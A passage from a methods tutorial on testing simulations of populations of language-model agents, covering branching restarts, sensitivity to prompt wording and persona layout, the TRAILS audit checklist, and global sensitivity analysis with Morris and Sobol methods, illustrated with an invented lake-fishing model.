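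Clusters show that runs end differently, but they don't show when the runs diverged. To find out, a tester can save the complete state of a run at several points and restart it many times from each, with new random draws. The share of these *branches* that end in collapse estimates the probability of collapse from that point. The table gives invented results for one of the lakes that collapsed, with 20 branches from each saved state.

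| Saved after round | Branches that collapsed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8 of 20 |
| 10 | 17 of 20 |
| 15 | 20 of 20 |

After round 5, the chance of collapse was still close to the overall rate of 35%. By round 10, collapse was likely, and by round 15 it was nearly certain, although the stock may still have looked healthy. The tester should therefore look for the cause in rounds 6 to 10, because the last rounds before the collapse would mostly show the effects of that cause.

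A single run shows when its own fate was settled. To find out how early this happens in general, the tester needs branches from several runs saved after the same round. Let *q* be the overall probability of collapse and *q*_t the probability given the state of a particular run after round *t*. The share of the outcome already settled by then is

*S*(*t*) = variance of *q*_t between runs / [*q*(1 − *q*)].

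*S*(*t*) is zero if all runs still have the same chance of collapse, and one if every run's outcome is already certain. Suppose that after round 10, five of eight runs have a 5% chance of collapse and three have an 85% chance. The average chance is 35% and the variance is 0.15, so *S*(10) is 0.15/(0.35 × 0.65), or about 0.66. This means that about two thirds of the variance in outcomes is settled in the first tenth of the run. For the Pólya urn, the corresponding formula gives the *n*/(*n* + 2) from before. With few branches per state, random error in the estimated probabilities inflates *S*(*t*) unless the tester corrects for it.

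Branching from the start also helps. In the lake simulation, the seed sets which agents can see one another. If every restart with one network collapses and every restart with another survives, the network determines the outcome before any agent fishes. The outcome would then be sensitive to starting conditions, and the remedy would be a better network. If restarts with the same network end in both ways, events during the run must matter.

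Branches can also test a suspected cause. The tester restarts the same saved state in two versions, one unchanged and one with a single change, such as removing the memory of a large catch. Each version needs several branches, because even two unchanged branches may end differently.

Alisch and colleagues used altered restarts to test how an agent's history affects its behavior. In a separate world, they had added an agent with an authoritarian persona, and this agent had stopped acting by the end of the run. They restarted the world from its final state and gave the authoritarian agent's memory and conversation history to an ordinary agent, which kept its own persona. The ordinary agent took no actions in the next 24 hours, compared with 49 in an unaltered restart. When they gave the ordinary agent's memory and conversation history to the authoritarian agent, it took four actions instead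 of none.

In a further restart, the researchers swapped the histories of two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn. In the unaltered restart, Leonard's regular partner, Mary, had sent 574 messages to his account. After the swap, she sent none to that account and began writing to the one that now held Leonard's history. The friendship followed the stored history rather than the account or the persona. These are single restarts of one world, so the exact numbers may be partly due to chance, but they suggest that the effects of early events last in populations like this one largely because agents carry a written record of those events.

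A tester can also measure how stable a population's agreement is by trying to disrupt it. After their populations had agreed on a name, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used a different one. The whole population switched only when the number of these agents passed a critical threshold. It took a larger minority to overturn a name that populations tended to choose anyway than to overturn a less favoured one. Two runs may therefore look equally stable when undisturbed, even though a much smaller group of such agents could overturn the agreement in one of them.

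## Sensitivity to prompts, personas, starting positions and choice of model

Repeated runs of one configuration show how much the outcome varies by chance, but they all use the same prompts, personas and model. Adding more runs cannot show whether a slightly different prompt would have led to a different outcome, which can only be tested by changing the prompt.

Suppose a tester could have written the lake's prompt in many equally reasonable ways. Let σ_w be the standard deviation of the average final stock between wordings, and σ_r the standard deviation between runs with the same wording. If all *n* runs use one wording, their average, taken as an estimate for such wordings in general, has a variance of

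σ_w² + σ_r²/*n*.

More runs of the same wording shrink only the second term. If σ_w is 150 units and σ_r is 250, the standard error is 152 units after 100 runs and still 150 after 10,000. Splitting 100 runs evenly among ten wordings would reduce it to 54.

The usual confidence interval leaves out the first term, so extra runs make it more misleading. In this example, a 95% interval from 100 runs would contain the true average over wordings only about 25% of the time, and one from 1,000 runs about 8%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports the same problem when language models grade or label texts. Standard errors that ignored choices such as the prompt and the grading model were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

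Prompts and models can't be placed on a numerical scale. A tester who has tried regrowth rates of 0.2 and 0.4 can guess what happens at 0.3, but no prompt lies halfway between two others, so the tester can only try several versions and measure how much the outcome varies between them.

### One persona in three layouts

In a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Ye and colleagues, changing the layout of a persona cut cooperation between GPT-5.2 agents from 98.2% to 23.0%. The team wrote the persona as two plain sentences, as a bullet list and as a table with labels such as "Goal" and "Style". It tells the agent to maximise its long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns in the opponent's play, adjust its strategy and stay competitive. The game lasts ten rounds. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other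 gets nothing.

This table covers models from four families. It shows the percentage-point change in cooperation between two copies of the same model when the list or the table replaced the plain sentences.

| Model | Bullet list | Table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 (not significant) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

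A tester who used only DeepSeek, or who tried only the sentences and the table on GPT-5.2, would have concluded that layout hardly matters. Other changes had smaller effects that also depended on the model. Describing defection as exploiting the other person raised cooperation by 19.3 points for GPT-5.2 but had no significant effect for Claude or Gemini.

The software recorded a defection if it could not read an agent's answer after one retry, so a layout that led to more unreadable answers would seem to reduce cooperation. Testers should report how often answers are unreadable for each version, so that readers can check whether this explains a difference in results. Downes and colleagues found no such rate reported in 93% of the simulation papers they coded.

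### Whether two texts mean the same

A sceptic could object that the bullet list does not describe quite the same persona as the plain sentences. The list gives staying competitive its own line, while the sentences mention it only in a closing phrase. If agents defect more after reading the list, they may be responding sensibly to a difference in meaning.

This objection has some force against comparing the sentences with the list, but much less against comparing the list with the table. The list and the table contain the same four instructions, word for word, and differ only in their headings, labels and punctuation. GPT-5.2 cooperated 74.0 points more often with the table than with the list (97% versus 23%), and Claude 63.3 points more often. It seems unlikely that the label "Style" caused such a large difference, though it might make competitiveness sound like a matter of manner.

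Some changes of wording alter the meaning of a prompt. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (Williams and Hosseinichimeh, 2026) simulated an epidemic in a town of 100 ChatGPT agents that decide each day whether to stay at home. Replacing "knows about" the virus with "is aware of" in the agents' prompts made no detectable difference. Replacing it with "learns about" lowered the share of agents who went out by about 10 percentage points at the same level of infection, perhaps because "learns" suggests that the danger is new. The evidence for this effect is weaker than it looks, because the study used only five runs per condition and a model from around 2023, and counted each simulated day as an observation.

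Whether a difference in meaning matters depends on the claim. A claim that strategic agents cooperate must hold for any fair description of a strategic agent, including all three layouts, while a claim about agents with one exact prompt need only hold for that prompt. To reduce disputes, a tester can ask people who have not seen the results whether the versions amount to the same request. A tester can also use control prompts to check whether length alone explains an effect. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, a 2026 study of how instructions affect the amount of reasoning that coding agents do, included controls of matching length. These left the amount of reasoning within about 5% of normal, so the extra length did not explain the effects.

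### How interaction changes the effect

To see what interaction adds, Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and one, called tit-for-tat, copies the other player's last move. Let Δ_o be the change in the model's cooperation rate against opponent *o* when the layout changes. The average size of the effect against the four programs is

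*S*_fixed = (1/4) × Σ |Δ_o|.

The absolute values stop a rise against one opponent from cancelling a fall against another. *S*_LLM is the size of the effect when two copies of the model play each other, and the measure of amplification is

*A* = *S*_LLM − *S*_fixed.

*A* is positive if the effect was larger between two language-model agents and negative if it was smaller. The table shows the results, in percentage points, for the list and table formats compared with the plain sentences.

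| Model | List: *S*_fixed | List: *S*_LLM | List: *A* | Table: *S*_fixed | Table: *S*_LLM | Table: *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 75 | +48 | 59 | 1 | −58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 78 | +46 | 43 | 14 | −29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 36 | +29 | 7 | 36 | +29 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10 | 1 | −9 | 6 | 8 | +2 (not significant) |

For the bullet list, interaction amplified the effect in three model families and weakened it in the fourth. For the table, it weakened the effect in GPT-5.2 and Claude. Whether interaction amplifies the effect therefore depends on which texts the tester compares as well as on the model.

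Tests of single agents are therefore a poor guide to which wordings need attention. Against the simple programs, the table changed GPT-5.2's behaviour about twice as much as the list did, but between two GPT-5.2 agents, the table made almost no difference and the list had a very large effect. The naming game that Downes and colleagues rebuilt shows a similar mismatch. The wording that made all 20 populations settle on M made a single agent with an empty memory less likely to choose M (59% of the time instead of 68%).

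Feedback is a plausible cause. Two cooperating agents keep giving each other reasons to cooperate, so their cooperation can survive a small push towards defection, but a larger push can start a cycle of retaliation. *A* also reflects a difference in the design, because both players received the new layout in the two-agent games and only one did in the games against programs. Changing the persona of just one of the two agents would help separate these explanations. *S*_fixed also depends on the choice of programs. If a model almost never cooperates with a program that always defects, the layout can change little in those games, so including them lowers *S*_fixed.

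### The same test with 100 agents

The team also changed the persona layout in its simulated social network, where 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation interacted for 15 rounds. In each round, an active agent saw up to five recent posts from its neighbours and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. The personas contained the same facts either as a bullet list, with the agent's opinion as a number from −2 to 2, or as prose, with the opinion in words. The table shows how the results changed when prose replaced the list.

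| Model | Replies and reposts to other camps (points) | Assortativity | Share of interactions within a camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +5.15 | −0.194 | −0.051 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.93 | −0.002 (not significant) | +0.010 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.31 | −0.035 | −0.023 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −7.35 | −0.023 (not significant) | +0.072 |

Prose made agents interact more across camps with two of the models and less with the other two. Ye and colleagues did not calculate *A* here, because an agent's choices and the structure of a network have no common scale.

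With GPT-5.2, the layout barely changed the type of action agents took but did change whom they addressed. In paired runs, the same agent chose the same type of action in the same round 99.7% of the time, but the same target only 55.1% of the time. The 55.1% figure understates agreement on targets because the team counted pairs of decisions with no target, such as two new posts, as disagreements. Random sampling would also make some targets differ between two runs with the same layout. The change in interactions between camps is better evidence of the layout's effect because it is based on averages over 30 pairs of runs.

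### Auditing a claim with TRAILS

Ye and colleagues turned these lessons into a checklist, TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), which divides a tester's choices into two groups. Representation choices affect how the same simulation appears in the prompt, such as the layout of a persona or the order of instructions. Design choices change the simulation itself, such as its model, memory length or network.

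An accompanying audit card connects the tests to a claim. This is how it works for persona layout in the prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2:

1. State the claim and what must stay true. Here, two agents cooperate stably over ten rounds.
2. Classify the choice. Persona layout is a representation choice. It is also "context-irrelevant", because it has no counterpart in the social behaviour that the simulation is about.
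3. Before seeing results, record the versions, models and number of runs, and how much change the claim can tolerate. The versions here are the sentences, the list and the table, with 30 runs of each.
4. Report the effect with its uncertainty. The largest drop was 75.2 points, with a 95% interval from 62.0 to 88.3.
5. Give a verdict. Since an irrelevant choice overturned the claim, it is "implementation-sensitive".

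The other verdicts are "robust", "scope-limited" and "inconclusive". A claim is scope-limited if it holds only under some socially meaningful conditions, such as networks where people mostly know others who share their views.

The verdict can depend heavily on step 2. The team classed an agent's probability of being active in a round as irrelevant to echo chambers, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 increased assortativity in all four models. How often people use a social network is arguably a real social condition, though. If so, the result would narrow the claim instead of undermining it. Step 3 also matters. The team judged its claim about echo chambers inconclusive because it had no criterion for deciding whether the simulation contained an echo chamber.

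In an earlier paper, Ye and colleagues argue that stronger claims need stricter audits. A simulation that only suggests a hypothesis needs a few checks of prompt, seed and model, while one that supports a policy needs the most checks.

### When every agent starts in the same place

All runs can also share a setting that nobody deliberately chose. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) repeated a 2012 experiment in which groups of 16 people searched a hidden landscape for high payoffs. People did better when the links between them formed shorter paths, presumably because discoveries spread faster.

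In the new version, 16 copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b search a grid of 101 by 101 cells for 15 rounds. Each cell has a payoff from 0 to 100, and each agent sees the past choices and payoffs of three neighbours. The 480 games covered 60 landscapes and eight networks. The prompt did not specify where to start, and the agents chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first choices. All 16 agents therefore usually learned the payoff of the same cell, so seeing their neighbours' first choices gave them no new information.

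The team then reran the 480 games with a sentence added to the prompt that told agents to choose their first cell uniformly at random. The average payoff rose by 9.44 points, more than three times the difference between the best and worst networks. Each additional step in the average path between agents now lowered the payoff by 1.37 points (*p* = 0.003). With the default prompt, the estimate was 0.41 points and not significant.

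He and colleagues conclude that randomised starts restored the network effect. This makes sense, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the gain in payoff. The two estimates differ by 0.96 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.9 in one of the paper's two analyses and 0.5 in the other, so chance could explain the difference.

Hundreds of games with different landscapes did not produce varied starts. Different seeds might not have either, because sampling adds little variety when nearly all the probability is on one answer. Sometimes the program varies more between runs than the tester realises. In the conversations that Kong and colleagues studied, runs differed even at temperature zero because each run gave the agents new names and identifiers.

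Telling a model to choose at random is unreliable. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100 answered 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model answered 37 in 52% of calls. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same number every time it was asked for one between −10 and 10. The instruction worked better in the search experiment, where the agents' first choices were on average at least 42 cells apart, compared with about 52 for truly random points.

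Giving agents different personas does not guarantee different choices. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) describes groups of 40 agents with varied personas that still converged on one option, usually the one that seemed most rational. Mixing models may produce more varied choices. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), agents earned a reward for giving different answers, yet two copies of the same model gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 9% for pairs of different models.

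The safest method is to draw values with an ordinary random number generator and pass them to the model, as *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) recommends for random numbers. In the lake example, the program could draw each agent's first catch and let the model decide from the second round on. The tester should also list the first actions from every run before looking at the outcomes. If all fifty agents open with the same catch in every run, the ensemble contains no information about other openings.

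### Crossing wordings with models

A tester can check for these problems with a planned set of runs:

1. List the choices that should not matter to the claim, such as the layout of personas, the order of instructions, the format of memories and the agents' names.
2. Write several equivalent versions of the prompt. Messing requires that they keep the task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring the same.
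3. Run every version with every model, several times each.
4. Estimate how much the outcome varies between wordings, separately for each model.
5. Limit the claim to what held across the versions and models tested.

Step 4 treats wording as a *random factor*, because the versions tested represent a larger set of prompts the tester might have written. It treats the model as a *fixed factor*, because testers usually choose models deliberately and want to know about those particular ones. Averaging over models would also hide differences such as the one for persona layout, where the same change cut cooperation by 75 points in one model and by one point in another.

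Suppose a tester makes 20 lake runs with each of five wordings of the prompt, using one model. The average final stocks are 620, 590, 410, 640 and 560 units, and runs with the same wording have a standard deviation of 250 units. The overall average is 564 units. Its 95% interval is about ±50 units if the tester ignores the wordings and treats the runs as 100 replicates, but ±113 units if the tester treats the five averages as the observations. The wider interval is the right one for a claim about prompts of this kind.

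Chance differences between runs account for 250²/20, or 3,125, of the 8,330 variance in the five averages. The remaining 5,205 is the estimate of σ_w², so σ_w is about 72 units. Spreading the same 100 runs over 20 wordings, with five runs each, would lower the standard error from 41 to about 30 units.

Each prompt wording needs several runs, because a single run can't separate the wording's effect from chance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variance in its models' output to repeated sampling of the same prompt.

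Testing every combination of choices soon requires a large number of runs. Five wordings, four models and 20 runs of each combination make 400 lake runs, or two million model calls. A small pilot can show which choices are worth varying. Wording does not always matter much. In a safety test that Messing analysed, it accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of grading model accounted for 43.8%. But the models in that test did not interact, so the result is weak evidence about populations.

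Testers who claim a difference between two conditions should check whether it remains when the prompts are reworded. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had 12 agents repeatedly decide how much of a 10-token allowance to give to a shared fund. In one condition, the agents could discuss their choices, report what they expected of each other and favour partners they rated well. With the standard prompt, agents running on Llama 3.1 8B gave 1.05 tokens more in this condition than without any of these features, but the increase was not significant. With a minimal prompt, they gave 3.77 tokens less. Muralidharan and colleagues made only five runs of each version, and they say that the prompts differ in more than wording. Asking agents about their expectations had a more consistent effect, raising contributions in all 16 combinations of four models and four temperatures.

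Rewording a prompt often changes the size of an effect more than its direction. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, all four paraphrases of a request to consider several approaches made every tested model reason more, but the increase ranged from 3.0-fold to 6.7-fold. It is therefore safe to say that such requests increase reasoning in those models, but not that they triple it. Exact rates can be even less stable. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of agents left to direct their own work, a Qwen model stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, in none with one rewording and in all with another. With ten runs of each version, these results support only the claim that the rate depends on the prompt.

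## Parameter sweeps and global sensitivity analysis

Numerical inputs, unlike prompts, lie on a scale, so a tester can do a *parameter sweep*, a planned series of runs that varies one or more inputs over chosen values. *Sensitivity analysis* then measures how much each input, alone or together with others, changes the outcome.

Changing one input at a time takes the fewest runs, but it can miss effects that appear only when two inputs change together. Methods that vary all the inputs can detect these effects, but they need hundreds or thousands of configurations. With either approach, two configurations can give different results by chance, even if the inputs that changed have no effect.

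### Two harmless changes that together empty the lake

Suppose each of the fifty agents takes exactly 1.4 units a round, or 70 in total, so that nothing is random. The table shows the stock after 100 rounds.

| Regrowth rate | Start with 1,000 units | Start with 400 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 844 | 844 |
| 0.3 | 699 | 0 |

A tester who starts from the top left cell and changes one input at a time will find that slower regrowth lowers the final stock by 145 units and that a smaller starting stock makes no difference. Adding these two effects predicts a final stock of 699 units when both inputs change, but the lake collapses in round 21. With a regrowth rate of 0.3 and 400 units at the start, only about 66 units grow back in the first round. That is less than the agents take, and the shortfall widens as the stock shrinks. The 699-unit gap between the prediction and the result is the *interaction*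 between the two inputs.

*Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models* (Hamis, Stratiev and Powathil, 2019) calls an analysis *local* if it changes one input at a time while the others keep their standard values, and *global* if it changes all of them together. A local sweep is still useful for showing how an output responds to one input, such as a sudden drop in the final fish stock once the catch limit exceeds some value.

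If runs can end in different ways, the tester should compare more than averages. Hamis and colleagues recommend the *A-measure*, the probability that a random run of one configuration has a higher outcome than a random run of another, with ties counting half. Suppose five runs with one catch limit end with stocks of 840, 820, 810, 0 and 0 units, and five with another end with 800, 790, 780, 770 and 0. The first limit has the lower average (494 against 628) because two of its runs collapsed instead of one, but its A-measure is 0.64, so a run with that limit is more likely to end with the higher stock.

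### Choosing which configurations to run

The most thorough design is a full grid, which includes every combination of the chosen values. For the lake's eight inputs, a full grid has 2⁸, or 256, configurations with two values per input and 65,536 with four. A one-at-a-time sweep with four values per input needs only 25 configurations, the standard one plus three more for each input.

These 25 configurations cover very little of the space of possible combinations. If the standard configuration is in the middle of every range, all the configurations in a one-at-a-time sweep lie within the largest ball that fits inside the box of possible values. With two inputs, this ball is a circle that covers 79% of a square, but with eight inputs it fills only 1.6% of the box. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes such sweeps as unsuitable for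 simulations with many inputs.

A *Latin hypercube sample* spreads a limited number of configurations more widely. To choose 200 configurations, the tester divides each input's range into 200 equal slices and draws one value from each slice. The tester then shuffles each input's list of values separately. The first configuration gets the first value on every list, the second gets the second, and so on. Each input takes up to 200 different values instead of four. Whole-number inputs, such as messages per round, need rounding.

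This design is good for finding unexpected regions and for fitting a statistical model to the results. However, neighbouring configurations differ in every input, so the tester can't isolate the effect of one input by comparing two of them. Morris and Saltelli designs, which the next two subsections explain, include pairs of configurations that differ in only one input.

All these designs assume that every input has a meaning in every configuration. Suppose the tester adds a ninth input, the maximum length of a message, which has no meaning when agents may not send messages. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model*, Pianet, Lesquoy and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with a farming simulation of up to 14 inputs, where the date and dose of a third fertiliser application exist only if the farmer makes three applications. They explain that filling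 in default values for the missing inputs hides the influence of the choice that removed them. They instead sample only valid combinations and rank the inputs with a method that accounts for which ones are active. For the lake, a simpler solution would be to analyse the runs with and without messages separately.

### Morris screening

A tester with eight inputs often wants to know first which ones to ignore. The Morris method provides a rough ranking from many small one-at-a-time comparisons, made from different starting points:

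1. Rescale each input so that its range runs from 0 to 1, and allow four levels: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.
2. Pick a random configuration from these levels, run it and record the outcome.
3. Change one randomly chosen input by a fixed step, usually 2/3, and run the new configuration. The change in the outcome divided by the change in the input is the *elementary effect*.
4. Continue from the new configuration by changing another input, until every input has changed once. This *trajectory* has nine configurations and gives one elementary effect for each of the eight inputs.
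5. Repeat from other random starting points.
6. For each input, calculate the average absolute size of its elementary effects, *μ\**, and their standard deviation.

A high *μ\** means the input matters. Taking absolute values prevents effects in opposite directions from cancelling out. For example, seeing more of the other agents might protect the lake when most agents are restrained and endanger it when most are selfish. The standard deviation is high if the effect depends on the other inputs or on where in its range the input starts, but it can't distinguish between the two.

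In the two-input example above, raising the starting stock adds nothing at the higher regrowth rate and 699 units at the lower one, so its *μ\** is about 350. Raising the regrowth rate adds 145 or 844 units, depending on the starting stock, so its *μ\** is about 494. The local sweep found no effect of the starting stock because it used only one regrowth rate.

With *k* inputs, *t* trajectories require *t*(*k* + 1) configurations. Twenty trajectories for the lake require 180 configurations, or 1,800 runs with ten replicates of each.

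Chance also produces elementary effects. If runs of the same configuration have a standard deviation of 250 units, the difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard deviation of 112 units. Dividing by the step of 2/3 raises this to 168. An input with no effect would then have a *μ\** of about 134 units and a standard deviation that could be mistaken for a sign of interaction. The tester can measure this noise level by adding a dummy input, such as a number that no agent sees. This adds one configuration per trajectory, or 200 runs in total. Any input with a *μ\** close to the dummy's has no detectable effect.

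Discarding an input that matters is the more serious mistake, because the later analysis will then hold it fixed. Barbedienne and colleagues describe a variant that reduces this risk by collecting extra elementary effects for inputs that seem unimportant.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices measure how much of the variance in an outcome comes from each input. The tester first decides which values each input can take and how likely each value is. If θ_i is one input and θ_−i stands for all the others, the *first-order index* is

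*S*_i = Var(E[*Y* | θ_i]) / Var(*Y*).

To calculate the numerator, fix θ_i at one value, average the outcome over all the other inputs, and see how much this average varies as θ_i changes. The *total index* also includes every interaction that involves the input:

*T*_i = E[Var(*Y* | θ_−i)] / Var(*Y*).

The tester fixes every input except θ_i, measures the variance of the outcome as θ_i changes, and averages this variance over different settings of the other inputs.

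The four lakes in the example are enough to calculate both indices by hand if all four combinations are equally likely. The average final stock is (844 + 844 + 699 + 0)/4, or about 597 units, and the variance is about 122,200.

- **Regrowth rate, first-order.** The average stock is 844 at the higher rate and 349.5 at the lower one. Both are about 247 units from the overall average, so their variance is 247², or about 61,100. Dividing by 122,200 gives 0.50.
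- **Starting stock, first-order.** The averages are 771.5 and 422, about 175 units from the overall average. Their variance is about 30,500, which gives 0.25.
- **Regrowth rate, total.** If the lake starts with 1,000 units, the outcome is 844 or 699, with a variance of about 5,300. If it starts with 400, the outcome is 844 or 0, with a variance of about 178,100. The average of these variances is 91,700, which gives 0.75.
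- **Starting stock, total.** The variance is zero at the higher regrowth rate and about 122,200 at the lower one. The average is 61,100, which gives 0.50.

The first-order indices add up to 0.75, and the remaining quarter of the variance comes from the interaction. Both total indices include the interaction, so they add up to 1.25. The starting stock, which seemed irrelevant in the local sweep, is therefore involved in half of the variance.

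The indices depend on when the tester measures the outcome. After the first round, the starting stock accounts for more than 99% of the variance, because the stock has had little time to regrow. The indices also depend on the parameter ranges. If the tester considered only regrowth rates close to 0.4, the starting stock would have no effect on the final stock.

With more inputs and continuous ranges, the tester has to estimate the indices from a sample. A Saltelli design starts with two independent tables of random configurations, A and B, with *N* rows each. For every input, the tester makes another copy of table A and replaces that input's column with the one from table B. Each row of this copy differs from the same row of A only in that input. If *y* is the outcome for a row of A and *y*′ the outcome for the matching row of the copy, the total index is approximately

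*T*_i ≈ Σ (*y* − *y*′)² / [2*N* × Var(*Y*)].

The copy and table B share only that one input, so how closely their outcomes move together gives the first-order index. *SSRCA* (2025), a study of sensitivity analysis for agent-based models, used the free software package SALib for both the sampling and the calculation.

The design has *N*(*k* + 2) configurations for *k* inputs. For eight inputs and *N* = 512, that is 5,120 configurations, or 51,200 runs with ten replicates of each. The table compares the designs for the lake at 5,000 model calls per run.

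| Design | Configurations | Runs with 10 replicates | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, 4 values per input | 25 | 250 | 1.25 million |
| Morris, 20 trajectories | 180 | 1,800 | 9 million |
| Latin hypercube, 200 configurations | 200 | 2,000 | 10 million |
| Full grid, 2 values per input | 256 | 2,560 | 12.8 million |
| Saltelli, *N* = 512 | 5,120 | 51,200 | 256 million |
| Full grid, 4 values per input | 65,536 | 655,360 | 3.3 billion |

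### Chance as a source of variance

The calculation by hand was simple because each configuration had only one possible outcome. Baker, Barbillon and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models*, describe the outcome of a simulation with chance as an average that depends on the inputs plus noise whose variance may also depend on them. If θ stands for all the inputs together, the variance over all runs has two parts:

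Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | θ]) + E[Var(*Y* | θ)].

The variance of an output across all runs has two parts. The first is the variance between the averages of different configurations, and the second is the average variance between runs of the same configuration. Only the first part can come from the inputs' effects on the average.

Suppose that over the full ranges of the lake's eight inputs, the configurations' true averages have a standard deviation of 300 units, and repeated runs of the same configuration have a standard deviation of 250. The variances are then 90,000 and 62,500, so chance accounts for 41% of the variance in single runs. Averaging *r* replicates of each configuration divides the noise variance by *r*. With ten replicates, the noise variance falls to 6,250, or 6.5% of the variance of the replicate averages.

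The remaining noise distorts the two Sobol indices in opposite directions. It enlarges the total variance, so it lowers every first-order index. But each total index comes from differences between pairs of configurations, and noise makes these differences larger. If *V* is the variance of the true averages, the tester will on average find

observed *S*_i = *S*_i × *V* / (*V* + σ²/*r*)

observed *T*_i = (*T*_i × *V* + σ²/*r*) / (*V* + σ²/*r*).

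The table applies these formulas to two inputs. One has a true first-order index of 0.30 and a true total index of 0.50, and the other has no effect.

| Replicates | First-order index (true value 0.30) | Total index (true value 0.50) | Total index of an input with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

With one run per configuration, a tester could conclude that all eight inputs interact strongly when the apparent interactions are mostly due to chance. With two or more replicates, the tester can estimate σ² and subtract σ²/*r* from the denominator of both indices, and from the numerator of the total index only. This removes the distortion on average but not the random error in the estimates. The tester must also decide whether to use runs for more replicates or more configurations, a trade-off that Baker and colleagues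 regard as a central problem in designing such experiments.

### Inputs that change the spread

An input can leave the average unchanged and still be important. Hart, Alexanderian and Gremaud (2016), in *Efficient Computation of Sobol' Indices for Stochastic Models*, show this with the formula

*Y* = *μ* + *σW*.

Here *μ* and *σ* are two inputs and *W* is random noise with an average of zero. *μ* varies evenly between 0 and 1, and *σ* between 1 and *L* + 1. Averaging over the noise leaves only *μ*. A sensitivity analysis of the averages therefore gives *μ* an index of 1 and *σ* an index of 0, however large *L* is, even though *σ* determines how far single runs fall from the average.

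Their alternative is to calculate the indices separately for each seed. With *W* fixed, the first-order index of *σ* is *L*²*W*²/(1 + *L*²*W*²), so it varies from seed to seed, averaging about 0.67 for *L* = 3. The resulting distribution of indices shows the tester how much an input's importance depends on chance.

In the lake example, the agents' sampling temperature could act like *σ*. A higher temperature might produce both more full lakes and more empty ones without changing the average stock, so the right analysis depends on what the tester wants to know.

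| Quantity to analyse | What its indices show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Average over replicates | Which inputs raise or lower the typical level | Misses inputs that change only the spread |
| Variance between replicates | Which inputs make runs less predictable | Ten replicates give only a rough estimate of a variance |
| Probability of an ending | Which inputs make collapse more likely | Ten replicates can give only multiples of 10% |
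| Outcome for each fixed seed | How the importance of inputs varies with chance | The seed must control every random draw |

For safety tests, the most useful output to analyze is often the probability of a bad ending, such as collapse. When about half of runs collapse, an estimate of that probability from ten replicates has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the tester should correct for noise or run more replicates.

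The analysis by seed is hard to apply to language-model agents. Hart and colleagues calculate that estimating only the first-order indices takes *N*(*k* + 1) runs per seed, which is 4,608 for the lake with *N* = 512. All the runs for a given seed must also use the same random draws, but the seed often doesn't control the language model's sampling.

### Three methods on one simulated population

A comparison of three methods on one agent-based model shows how much the choice matters. In the model, which resembles the lake, agents move over a grid and harvest a renewable resource that grows and spreads. They need energy to survive and reproduce. The model has 15 inputs, and the outcome is the average number of agents in the second half of a 1,000-step run.

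| Method | Runs | What it revealed | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, 11 values per input, 10 replicates | 1,650 | Extinction thresholds for 11 of the 15 inputs | Interactions |
| Regression on 1,000 random configurations, 5 replicates | 5,000 | A ranking of the inputs' separate effects | More than half of the variance, with a straight-line fit |
| Sobol indices from a Saltelli design, no replicates | 17,000 | More than half of the variance came from interactions | Why an input mattered, and where |

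The one-at-a-time sweep was the only method that showed how the population died out. As the resource spread faster between cells, the number of agents fluctuated more widely until it reached zero. At intermediate speeds, the population died out in only some replicates.

The regression fitted poorly because many populations died out while a few grew very large. Of the 1,000 configurations, 14 accounted for a quarter of the variance. Adding nonlinear and interaction terms, for 606 coefficients in all, raised the share of variance explained from about 45% to only 70%.

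The Sobol analysis showed that the cost of harvesting mattered, but not whether it caused extinction or only reduced the number of surviving agents. Its estimates were imprecise despite the 17,000 runs, and some confidence intervals extended below zero even though a share of variance cannot be negative. In a separate check on a formula that adds two inputs, the estimates were still off by 10% to 20% with base samples of nearly 5,000. A base sample of 512 may therefore be too small for more than a rough ranking, although some newer formulas for estimating the indices are more accurate.

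The researchers recommend starting with a one-at-a-time sweep over wide ranges, and they agree that a global method should follow to detect interactions. The sweep is useful for understanding a population, because a plot with a sudden drop is more informative than a single index. But it is a poor way to decide which inputs to discard, as the starting stock of the lake shows.

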